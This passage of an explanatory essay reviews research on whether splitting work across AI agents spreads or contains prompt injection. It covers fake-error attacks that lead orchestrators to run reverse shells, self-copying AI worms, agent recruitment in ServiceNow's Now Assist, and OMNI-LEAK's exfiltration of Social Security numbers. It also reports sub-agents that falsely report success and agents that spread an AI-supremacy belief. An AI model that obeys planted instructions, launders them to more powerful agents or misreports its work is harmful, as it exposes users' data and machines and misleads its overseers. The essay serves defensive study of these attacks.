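# Does splitting work across AI agents spread prompt injection or contain it?

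## Prompt injection, delegation and the two opposing claims

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in content that the model processes, and the model then follows them. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that can search a mailbox, open a web page, run code or send a message. Developers now often divide work among several agents that pass tasks and results to one another, and security researchers disagree about how this affects the risk. Some hold that it gives the attacker more places to insert instructions and more agents to reach. Others hold that one particular division, in which one model plans and a different model reads, is the strongest defence available.

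### An assistant that reads and sends email

A language model only produces text, so an assistant that can read its user's email and send messages needs a convention for using tools. The software developer Simon Willison describes one in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), a blog post that comes up throughout this debate. The assistant's developer tells the model to write a fixed pattern of text whenever it needs a tool. Ordinary code scans the output for that pattern, runs the tool and puts the result into the model's next prompt, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools return therefore sit in a single context, separated only by text markers.

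So anyone who can write to the user can put text in front of the model. In Willison's example the user asks for a summary of recent mail, and one of the messages tells the assistant to delete the whole mailbox. OpenAI staged a more elaborate case against the agent in its Atlas browser, described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). A planted email directed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the planted email while working on it, resigned on the user's behalf and never wrote the reply. (OpenAI's own automated attacker found this exploit in testing, so nobody lost a job.)

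Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive through an email, web page, file or tool result. In direct injection, they come from the person typing to the system. Here, "untrusted content" means any text or data that someone other than the user or the system's builder could have written or altered.

Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field. Developers solved it with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from running the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have such a fix. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Training and clever formatting make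 models follow planted instructions less often, but they don't create that separation. OpenAI also says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Computer security has an older name for the underlying fault, the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the nearly true story of a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. A user asked the compiler to write some debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy argued that this happened because the compiler ran with authority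 from two sources and had no way to keep them apart.

The email assistant fits the description closely because it holds the user's authority over the mailbox and takes in text from strangers. Hardy's solution for his compiler was to attach to each request the specific permission that belongs to it, so that the user's request could never draw on the compiler's own rights. David C thinks a language model is "inherently confusable" and that builders should instead reduce the likelihood of an attack and limit its impact. He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Random correspondents are not allowed to send mail from the user's account, so by this rule a model that reads their mail should not be able to either. An assistant that must both read and send mail therefore cannot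 be one model with one set of tools.

### Dividing the work

In the most common arrangement, an orchestrator divides the task, delegates the parts to sub-agents and combines the results they report back. The email assistant might have a mail reader, a calendar agent and a sender as sub-agents, with an orchestrator that talks to all three and to the user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the orchestrator calls each sub-agent as if it were a tool, and each sub-agent treats the orchestrator as its user.

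The agent that reads mail cannot send it, and the agent that sends mail never opens the mailbox. This appears to satisfy the rule of thumb, but the reader still reports to the orchestrator. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes between the data in such reports, such as the contents of a message, and the metadata (status updates, error messages and progress notes), which the orchestrator uses to decide which agent to call next. If the orchestrator reads all of this as ordinary text, a stranger's email can indirectly influence its decisions.

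### The claim that division spreads the attack

One argument that delegation amplifies prompt injection is that every sub-agent in contact with the outside world gives attackers a way in, and a system that delegates freely tends to have more such contact. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) also describes three mechanisms that a single model does not have. Messages between agents bypass a filter at the system's outer edge. Shared tools let a weak agent use the powers of a strong one. Agents also tend to accept one another's output, so a compromised sub-agent can steer the orchestrator above it.

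The last of these mechanisms is the most worrying, because an attack can gain authority as it passes between agents. A request that would be suspect in a stranger's email looks like a colleague's honest work when it appears in a sub-agent's report. Triedman and colleagues describe these sub-agents as confused deputies that launder the attacker's requests, and argue that the system can be compromised even when each agent would resist injection alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues call it boundary laundering when untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction because one agent passes it to another.

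Injected text can also get agents to copy it. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (roughly, "Prompt injection has learned to reproduce through emails, files and code comments"), reports on an OpenAI experiment in which a planted email got an assistant to quote the whole message in its reply, so the next AI to read the thread would have received the same instructions. OpenAI saw this only in simulated environments. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a single vulnerability could spread to every agent in a network where agents talk to each other without a central orchestrator.

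### The claim that division contains the attack

Advocates of the opposing case assume that an attacker will compromise some model, so they design the system so that the attacker gains very little when that happens. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the governing principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger consequential actions.

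In the purest version, a privileged planner decides which actions the system takes and never sees untrusted content. A quarantined reader processes that content but has no tools, and the planner never reads its output as free text. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) says such designs offer "structural guarantees that do not depend on whether the model resists injection". This is a much stronger guarantee than any filter or training method can offer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) also calls CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, a strong defence against prompt injection.

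Supporters of the guarantee admit that it limits what the system can do. A planner that cannot read the email cannot change its plan based on its contents, so the system cannot handle tasks that require such changes. Wang and colleagues warn that isolation may severely reduce an agent's usefulness on complex work.

Willison makes both claims in his 2023 post. He proposes pairing a privileged model with a quarantined one, and he warns readers to be extremely careful about chaining, the practice of feeding one model's output into another, because the output can carry the injection. The claims are compatible because they apply to different designs. An ordinary sub-agent that reads the mail and reports back in prose is an example of chaining. A quarantined model does much the same reading, but ordinary software keeps its output away from the privileged model. Both designs have two models and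 would look alike on a diagram, which probably explains a good part of the disagreement. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model defeats the protection.

### Entry, reach and harm

People who argue about whether division makes a system "more vulnerable" often have different quantities in mind. It helps to give them separate names.

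- Entry is the chance that an attacker hijacks at least one agent in the system.
- Reach is the chance that the hijack, once it has happened, gets as far as an agent able to do harm.
- Harm is the damage that this agent can do.

For a single email assistant with full access, reach is close to certain because the model that reads the planted message is also allowed to send email. Splitting the assistant into several agents can raise entry while lowering reach, so measuring only one of them captures only half of the effect. Harm depends instead on which tools the last agent in the line has. David C suggests estimating harm by imagining that the attacker has direct access to those tools.

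*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) draws a related distinction. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The paper compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to fool the worker, so it caps the refunds in software. The cap limits harm but doesn't affect entry or reach.

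Published success rates do not all measure the same thing either. Paul and Nandy count an attack as successful when the target agent does something outside its permitted scope, which is nearer to entry. Triedman and colleagues count one when the system runs the attacker's code, which requires both entry and reach. A reader can therefore learn very little from comparing the two percentages.

### Two toy calculations

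The numbers here are made up, and serve only to show how the arithmetic behind each claim works.

In a toy calculation of how an injection enters a system, five sub-agents each read one document containing planted instructions, and each has a 2% chance of following them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one sub-agent follows the instructions is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. With twenty sub-agents, it would be about 33%.

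A rate of 2% is plausible. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But a single agent that read the same five documents would face the same five risks, so the usual comparison of 9.6% for five agents with 2% for one is unfair. Splitting the work raises the chance that an injection gets in only when it adds reading, for instance because the system consults more sources or because agents read each other's output.

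It is also doubtful that the five readers fail independently. They probably run on the same model, so a text that fools one will tend to fool the rest. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this risk of correlated failure for systems in which identical models check one another. If an attack always fooled either all five readers or none, the chance that it fooled at least one would be 2%, but a successful attacker would then have compromised all five. Whatever the correlation, that chance is between 2% and 10% as long as each reader's own probability of being fooled stays at 2%.

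I doubt that it would stay there, because attackers learn. OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas tries an injection in a simulator, examines how the agent responded, revises the text and tries again before choosing a final version.

**Toy calculation 2** combines entry and reach. For an attack on the divided email assistant to succeed, the planted message must get the mail reader to repeat the attacker's request in its report (probability 0.2), the orchestrator must turn the request into a task for the sender (0.3), and the sender must carry it out (0.5). The probability of success is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

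This multiplication is correct if 0.3 and 0.5 are the chances of passing those stages for attacks that have already passed the earlier ones. A tester who measures each stage separately and multiplies the results is assuming independence, which can cause a larger error here. Wording that got past the reader has already worked on a language model, perhaps the same one that runs the orchestrator. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the successes overlap as little as possible, to 20%, almost seven times the multiplied result, if they overlap as much as possible. The orchestrator may trust a sub-agent's report more than a stranger's email, which would make the multiplied result too low, but the reader's summary may also drop the attacker's wording, which would make it too high.

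An attacker can also easily send many emails. At a 3% success rate per attempt, fifty independent attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time, though real attempts are not independent. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. He still advises against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

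The strict planner-and-reader design is meant to reduce one of the multiplied chances to zero, instead of relying on all of them being small. If the planner never receives the reader's text, that text cannot make it add an action, however well the attacker writes. Correlation between the models then doesn't matter for that route. The remaining risks are software mistakes and attacks that corrupt the content of an approved action without changing which action the system takes.

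### Outside attackers and malicious users

All of this assumes an outside attacker who cannot talk to the system directly and instead plants content for an agent to read. Triedman and colleagues state that the user is the victim in their attacks, and they contrast this with jailbreaking, where the user tries to get forbidden behaviour out of a model.

Many studies test the second situation, or mix the two. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues classified, 17 concern direct injection by a malicious user and 20 concern indirect injection. Three of Paul and Nandy's fourteen attacks come through user input, and their overall success rate pools all fourteen. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* mainly tests direct injection and tool squatting, which means registering a deceptive tool or misrepresenting what a tool does.

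Failure rates for direct and indirect attacks can differ greatly. TechRepublic reports a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol on direct attacks, compared with the 3.77% for indirect ones. The tests differed in other ways too, so the attacker's position may not explain the whole gap, but a good result against one kind of attacker doesn't show that the model will resist the other.

The difference between a malicious user and an outside attacker matters even more for judging architectures. A malicious user writes directly to the orchestrator, so an experiment that starts there skips the stage where an outsider has to get past the reader, and it cannot show whether separating the reader helps. The planner-and-reader design trusts the user's request by definition, so it offers no protection against a malicious user. Willison adds a case in between, in which an outsider tricks an honest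 user into copying untrusted text into the request. The planner will then give the attacker's words the user's full authority.

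## How injected text moves from one agent to another

When work is split across agents, the one that reads outside content often has little power of its own. To do damage, an attacker's request usually has to reach a more powerful agent and look legitimate to that agent.

### One attack, hop by hop

Triedman and colleagues describe a simple case in which a user asks a multi-agent assistant to show the contents of a file, perhaps an attachment saved from an email. The assistant consists of an orchestrator, a file reader and a code executor. An attacker wrote the file and included a program that gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The attacker also added a fake error message, claiming that nobody can view the file without running it.

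The orchestrator asks the file reader to open the file. The file opens normally, but the text inside looks like an error message, so the file reader reports that it could not access the file and that someone needs to run it. Running the file now appears to be the way to finish the task, so the orchestrator tells the code executor to run it, and the attacker takes over the machine.

| Step | What the text looks like | Where it seems to come from | What the recipient can do |
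|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader opens the file | An error message followed by code | The computer's file system | Read files |
| The file reader reports back | A status report with a suggested fix | A sub-agent doing its job | Call any agent in the system |
| The orchestrator delegates | A short instruction to run a file | The orchestrator, which the sub-agent treats as its user | Run code on the user's machine |

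At each step, the request looks more ordinary and goes to an agent with more power. By the end it is just an instruction to run a named file, which a code executor normally receives. The malicious program can stay in that file without ever appearing in the agents' messages, so a filter that checks those messages might find only an error report and a file name.

A sub-agent's report can also leave out details that would have made the orchestrator suspicious. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that orchestrators that almost never erred when reading material themselves became less reliable when weaker sub-agents read it for them. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) models a similar route that ends with sending a message instead of running code. The orchestrator fetches private data and hands it to an agent that sends messages.

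Supporters of the planner-and-reader design can fairly reply that every hop requires the receiving model to read free text, and that the last hop also requires it to hold a privilege the attacker can use. The attack on the file would stop at the orchestrator if no agent could run code, or if the file reader's result came back as an opaque value, which the orchestrator can pass on by name but cannot read. A smaller change might also have helped. The operating system had returned a status showing that the file opened without an error, and ordinary software could have passed that status directly to the orchestrator.

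### Why orchestrators act on error messages

The fake error is data, because it is part of the file's contents, but it reaches the orchestrator in a sub-agent's report, where it looks like metadata. Builders want orchestrators to respond to errors, for example by trying another route when a web page fails to load. Triedman and colleagues think much of the value of multi-agent systems comes from adapting in this way.

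In their formal definition of the attack, a run of the system is likewise a sequence of actions, and each action's output helps determine the next. A hijack is an input that leaves the earlier actions unchanged and replaces the later ones with actions the attacker chose.

A file-reading agent can pass on injected text while doing what it was asked to do. When the orchestrator asks what is in a file, the reader reports the contents, including any planted instructions. A test of whether the reader follows planted instructions might therefore find nothing wrong with it, so a system can be vulnerable even when each of its agents resists injection.

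### What the 2025 experiments found

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. On AutoGen, they compared three ways of coordinating the agents: Magentic-One, whose orchestrator keeps a ledger of tasks; Selector, which is similar but has no ledger; and Round-Robin, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order. They ran the systems on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models.

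In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page. The page had instructions to download a file containing a reverse shell, a program that connects the user's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the user's computer. The researchers tried three styles of fake error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. They altered the code executor so that it recorded a successful attack without running the program.

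The attack's average success rate across models was 45% to 64%, depending on the framework and orchestrator. Three injection templates from earlier research succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the same systems.

Some of the published averages seem to be swapped, though. For all three AutoGen orchestrators, the average for the web attack equals the mean of the per-model results for an attack through a local file, and vice versa. If the per-model results are labeled correctly, the web attack averaged 67% to 77% on AutoGen, and the overall range was 45% to 77%. Results also varied widely, from MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which ran the attacker's code in 2% of trials, to AutoGen's Round-Robin with GPT-4o-mini, which ran it every time.

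When the user openly asked for a reverse shell, systems running on GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran one. When the request came through the web page, they ran one in 58% to 90% of trials. Apparently, safety training helped the model recognise a malicious user but didn't help much when the request looked like a step in an honest task.

Refusals by individual agents did not reliably stop the attack either. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce the malicious program. The file-browsing agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning people not to execute it, and the code executor ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator acted on that report, which was metadata, rather than on the warnings in the data, and ordered the coding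 agent to run the program.

Round-Robin suggests that adaptive orchestration is not the whole cause. It runs agents in a fixed order, so a fake error cannot change which agent goes next, yet the attack worked about as well there as on the other AutoGen systems. This is probably because each agent sees part of the history of what the others did, so the agents that write and run code could read the fake error and act on it when their turn came.

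These experiments also lack a single-agent control. They show that an attack aimed at the coordination between agents works much better than older attacks on the same systems. But one agent with all the same tools might also have treated the fake error as real, so it's unclear whether it would have been safer.

### Later tests and newer models

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) compares a single agent with a Magentic-One team of agents. The researchers planted one malicious email in a real user's mail archive and asked ordinary questions that caused the system to retrieve it. The email was meant to make the system run a script that steals SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. With GPT-4o, the single agent ran the script 2% to 4% of the time, and the team ran it 56% to 80% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 4% to 26% for the single agent and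 36% to 56% for the team.

The researchers suggest that each agent has too little information to judge the request. The code executor receives Python from a "trusted" teammate, but not the planted email or the user's question. This is plausible, but the researchers also rewrote the attack for the multi-agent system, using a template from earlier work on such systems. Some of the gap may come from the better-adapted attack, and the test doesn't measure how much.

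Paul and Nandy measured injection between agents more directly. In their six-agent system for analysing financial documents, injection through messages from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks on the orchestrator's coordination 28% of the time. The orchestrator was a target in eight of their fourteen kinds of attack. They tested each kind on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B but reported only the highest of the three rates, so these percentages overstate the risk for a typical model of that generation.

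All of these models are old now. Test results for newer ones are less alarming, but the tests mostly measure single steps of the attack rather than the complete route.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that is the largest source of evidence on the step where an agent reads planted content. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the full conversation, which an outside attacker normally can't.

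The apparent source of a message seems to matter a lot to whether an injection succeeds. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark that delivers injections through different channels, tested GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models. Injection through a group chat succeeded against all five, while injection through email succeeded only 2% to 20% of the time. If agents trust a chat message more than an email, they may also trust a sub-agent's report more, though a report is not the same as a chat message.

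*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records one run in which an orchestrator accepted a report too easily. The user asked an orchestrator running on Minimax-M3 to free disk space with an installed clean-up tool whose script contained destructive commands. The orchestrator never opened the script and handed the whole job to a sub-agent, which read the script, ran it in its "safe" mode and reported that it had recovered 476 MB. The orchestrator adopted the report without having it checked. One run can't establish how often this happens, but it shows the same trust in another agent's status report on a 2026 model.

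Peters-Gill and colleagues report the best result for a newer model. With no added defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 injected tasks in MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent benchmark. They warn against calling the model robust on this basis, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for it. An attacker who adapts to the system would be a harder test. The percentages from 2025 therefore don't show how often a current system would fail. Injected text can still pass from a sub-agent to any orchestrator that reads its report as text.

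### Instructions that copy themselves

The attack on the file relied on the orchestrator choosing a dangerous agent. Instructions that get agents to copy them can spread without that choice. How far they spread depends on how the agents communicate, and the main studies make very different assumptions about this.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tests injected instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in a pipeline where a document reader passes its output to a series of other agents. The attack's success rate was about 20% lower when each agent saw only part of the message history than when every agent saw all of it, because a single agent that failed to copy the instructions broke the chain. With partial histories, an attack that did not copy itself struggled to get past two agents.

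In another simulation, agents in a town chatted in random pairs. The injected instructions spread through the whole town when they included a trick to make the agents' memory systems rate them as important. Without that trick, the instructions soon died out.

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) considers email assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when they write a new email. A poisoned message can sit in storage until the assistant retrieves it, and the assistant may then copy it into outgoing mail. According to the summary of the revised results in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm still copied itself and did its damage after 20 hops almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The conference version of the worm paper (Cohen, 2025) reports that each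 infected assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. These results come from laboratory simulations, not from a worm spreading on public email.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest simulation. It assumes that agents chat in random pairs and send each other images, which arrive unaltered and go into the recipient's memory. All the agents ran on the same model, LLaVA-1.5. One doctored image in one agent's memory infected almost all of a million simulated agents in 27 to 31 rounds of chat.

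Their mathematics also shows when an infection fails to spread. In each chat, one agent asks the questions and the other answers, and only the questioner can pass on the image. Let β be the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, for instance because newer images push the old one out of its memory. The infected share of the population, c, then changes at the rate

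dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

An infected agent asks the questions only half the time, so when infections are rare, it produces about β/2 new infections per round. It recovers with probability γ. The infection therefore dies out if β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share of agents levels off at 1 − 2γ/β.

This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents. Adding agents means more of them can be infected, but whether the infection keeps spreading depends on how easily it passes between two agents and how long each stays infected. As a hypothetical example, if a better model reduced β to 0.1, a 5% chance of recovery per round would be enough to stop the spread in a population of any size.

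Real agents rarely pass on everything unaltered. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, point out that in systems with shared memory, like the stored email in Cohen's worm, the architecture copies the text without any agent needing to be persuaded. They studied the harder case, in which an idea spreads only if agents adopt it and choose to pass it on. In their experiment, one of six agents working on a shared coding project started with instructions to spread a belief.

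A belief in AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily. Adoption was low when the first agent could contact only one colleague, because the ideas often didn't spread beyond that colleague.

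In a separate experiment with longer chains, each agent tended to reword the message, and the content drifted as a result. The text that survived best included instructions to copy it exactly. A short warning in the agents' system prompts stopped nearly all of the spread. However, the first agent got the idea from its own system prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether an outsider could inject it. The experiment also used a persuasive belief rather than a hidden command to use a tool.

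*AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates an attack that copies itself between separate agents on OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. It criticises the earlier worms for relying on simplified email assistants, which are less realistic than OpenClaw. OpenClaw agents keep files between sessions, so an infection can remain in those files after an agent's context is gone.

### A case in a commercial product

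Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that injected text could pass from one agent to another in Now Assist. Companies use Now Assist, an AI platform from the business software company ServiceNow, to automate work such as help-desk support.

Costello created a user who could submit help-desk tickets but could not read other people's. Acting as that user, he submitted a ticket with instructions hidden in its description. An administrator then asked an agent to process the ticket. This agent's job was to read and summarise tickets, but Now Assist lets agents find others that can do what they cannot. The agent recruited another that could edit records, and together they copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where he could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send data out by email.

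The agents ran with the administrator's privileges because the administrator had started the conversation. This made them confused deputies in Hardy's sense. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Three default settings made the route possible. The platform's standard models supported searching for other agents, agents deployed in the same place automatically joined the same team, and newly published agents were visible to their teammates. The Hacker News (2025) reported that ServiceNow said the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk.

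MIT's AI Agent Index lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident because the only attacker was Costello. His employer sells a product that monitors AI agents for this kind of behaviour. But ServiceNow did not dispute that its agents could behave this way, so the technical finding looks sound.

Costello recommends that a person approve each action by a powerful tool, and that companies put agents with different jobs in separate teams. If the ticket reader and the record editor had been in separate teams, the reader could not have recruited the editor, and dividing the work would have contained the attack. Some risk would remain, because a hijacked agent can still use whatever its teammates can do.

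## Experiments that vary the number and arrangement of agents

To find out whether splitting work amplifies prompt injection, researchers would have to run the same attack on one agent and on a team with the same model and tools. Few studies come close. Paul and Nandy tested their fourteen attacks on one six-agent system, without testing a single agent for comparison. *When Child Inherits* (2026) follows an injection through a network only after the first hijack has succeeded, so it measures how far the injection spreads but not how likely it is to get in.

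The studies that compare a single agent with a team get conflicting results, partly because some test attacks by outsiders and others test attacks by malicious users. Most of the tests used GPT-4o or other models of about the same age.

### How one database entry gets around access controls

*OMNI-LEAK* tests a company assistant that answers questions about employees. An orchestrator passes each question to an SQL agent, which queries a database and reports the answer in ordinary language. A notification agent can send emails. The database has a public table and a private one that holds employees' Social Security numbers. The SQL agent can open the private table only if the person using the assistant has permission, so an attacker without permission can't get the private data by talking to the assistant, however persuasive the request is.

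But the attacker can get an entry into the public table, perhaps by submitting a complaint that the company's software files automatically. The entry contains instructions that have no effect until someone with permission to see the private table asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in. The SQL agent reads the entry while looking for the answer. Because it is working for a privileged user, it can also open the private table. It fetches the Social Security numbers and sends them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to the attacker. The orchestrator passes the request on, and the notification agent sends the email.

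The access control correctly confirms that the person using the assistant has permission, but it cannot check whether the query came from that person's question or from the planted entry. Hardy found the same fault in his compiler.

The researchers wrote two versions of each of ten attacks, one for an attacker who knows how the database is organised and one for an attacker who doesn't. They ran every version ten times with each of five harmless questions, on databases of three sizes. They counted a leak only if the right numbers reached the right address.

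### What happened as the system grew

The researchers also tested a lone SQL agent, an orchestrator with only an SQL agent below it, and a larger system with two extra agents for reports and calendars. The table gives the average number of user queries per successful leak on the largest database, for an attacker who doesn't know how the database is organised. Lower numbers are worse for the user. Each figure comes from about 500 runs.

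| Model | SQL agent alone | Orchestrator and SQL agent | With notification agent | With two more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167 | 63 | 56 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 62 | 14 | 33 |
| o4-mini | no leaks | 450 | no leaks | no leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | 500 | no leaks | no leaks |

For GPT-4.1-mini, the change from 42 to 13 is an increase from 12 leaks in 500 runs to about 40. (Another table in the paper gives 9 instead of 13 for the system with a notification agent.) GPT-4.1 also leaks more often as the system grows. But when the attacker knows how the database is organised, GPT-4.1's figures are 10, 8, 18 and 72, so the largest system is the safest. The other three models show no steady trend.

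Reading the table from left to right is seriously misleading, because adding the notification agent changes the attack as well as the number of agents. The two smaller systems lack that agent and cannot send email, so the researchers gave the attacker the different goal of copying the private numbers into the public table.

When the attacker knew how the largest database was organised, Claude Sonnet 4 copied the numbers into the public table about once every 10 to 12 queries, but it never emailed them. In the logs, the SQL agent dismissed the planted entry as malicious in the email version of the attack but treated it as a real obstacle in the copying version. The researchers suspect that Claude's safety training covered phishing emails.

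Adding an orchestrator above the lone SQL agent leaves the attacker's goal unchanged, so this comparison is cleaner. It was made 30 times, across five models, three database sizes and both versions of the attacks. Leaks were more frequent with the orchestrator in 23 cases, less frequent in five and equally frequent in two. Some of the differences are tiny, but the direction is fairly clear. The paper doesn't explain it. One possible reason is that an orchestrator can send the SQL agent back to the database after reading its report, which gives the planted entry another chance to work.

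The report and calendar agents also leave the goal unchanged and play no part in the leak. Adding them made little difference with GPT-4.1-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker needed more than twice as many queries per leak, at least when they didn't know how the database was organised. So the number of agents has no consistent effect by itself.

The experiment also lacks the most useful control, a single agent that can both query the database and send email. Such an agent might leak as often as the team.

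The averages understate what a competent attacker could do. GPT-4.1 with a notification agent leaked once every 56 queries on average, but one of the ten attacks worked about once every ten queries, and an attacker would keep using that one. Even a rate of one in 500 could be enough, because, as the researchers point out, a company with 100 employees could reach 500 queries within five days.

### Mixing strong and weak models

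In the email version, Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked and GPT-4.1-mini leaked most often, so the researchers combined the two. With Claude as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini running the sub-agents, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries, which is not much better than a system that used GPT-4.1-mini throughout. With GPT-4.1-mini as the orchestrator and Claude running the sub-agents, the attacks always failed in four of six test conditions. They succeeded once every 84 queries in one of the other two and once every 250 in the other.

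In this test, using the strong model in the sub-agents mattered far more than using it in the orchestrator. The researchers found that GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the attacker's instruction in its report and obscured its purpose. Claude would probably have recognised the original wording, but it saw only the paraphrase. But the swap also changed the model behind the notification agent, so the test can't separate the effect of a weak model in the agent that read the instruction from that of a weak model in the notification agent.

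The public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives little support for the idea that two different models will fail on different attacks, so that one catches what the other misses. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models transferred to other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker who can fool a strong model can often fool a weaker one with the same text. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

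### Attacks written for one agent and attacks written for a team

The largest gap between one agent and a team appears in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, where GPT-4o rarely ran the script from the planted email when working alone but usually did as part of a Magentic-One team. The lone agent had similar abilities to the team, since it could search the mail archive, send email, look up contacts and run Python. The gap also wasn't explained by whether the agents found the email. When the researchers skipped the search and assumed that the agents already had the malicious text, the rates were 2% for the lone agent and 58% for the team.

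However, a different planted email got the lone agent to send a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in 92% to 100% of trials. The researchers tested the team only with the script, so it is unknown whether the team would have done better or worse against the phishing attack. The lone agent's 2% probably reflects GPT-4o's caution about suspicious code rather than any broad resistance to injection.

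When working alone, GPT-4o was less likely than GPT-4o-mini to run the script, but in the team it was at least as likely to. A model's ranking in single-agent tests may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. However, the researchers reworded the attack for the team and never tested that version on the lone agent, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the lone-agent and team results came from the wording. Each percentage is also based on only 50 trials.

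*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite result. The researchers tested an existing attack that puts malicious pop-ups on the screen of an agent using a computer. It succeeded 60% to 77% of the time against lone agents, depending on the model, and never against three multi-agent systems. In one of those systems, LangManus, the pop-up's instructions got into the agent that browses the web, but the division of work kept them from reaching the agent that could delete files.

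This comparison is unfair to the lone agents because the researchers judged them by a stricter standard. A lone agent failed if it clicked on a malicious pop-up, while a team failed only if it did something seriously harmful, such as deleting a file.

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack around the structure of each system, so that the malicious request looked like a normal subtask to every agent it passed through. It succeeded 40% to 78% of the time across the same three systems, arranged in five different ways. They needed no inside access, because they worked out which agents a system contained by sending it queries and reading the answers. A stranger usually can't query a company's private assistant, but could often buy the product it runs on and study that.

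Dividing the work among agents stopped an attack that didn't account for the division, but gave much less protection against attacks designed around it. Single agents are probably also more vulnerable to attacks tailored to them. Liang and colleagues did not design an equally careful attack for single agents, so their results can't show which setup is safer against a determined attacker.

### When the attacker is the user

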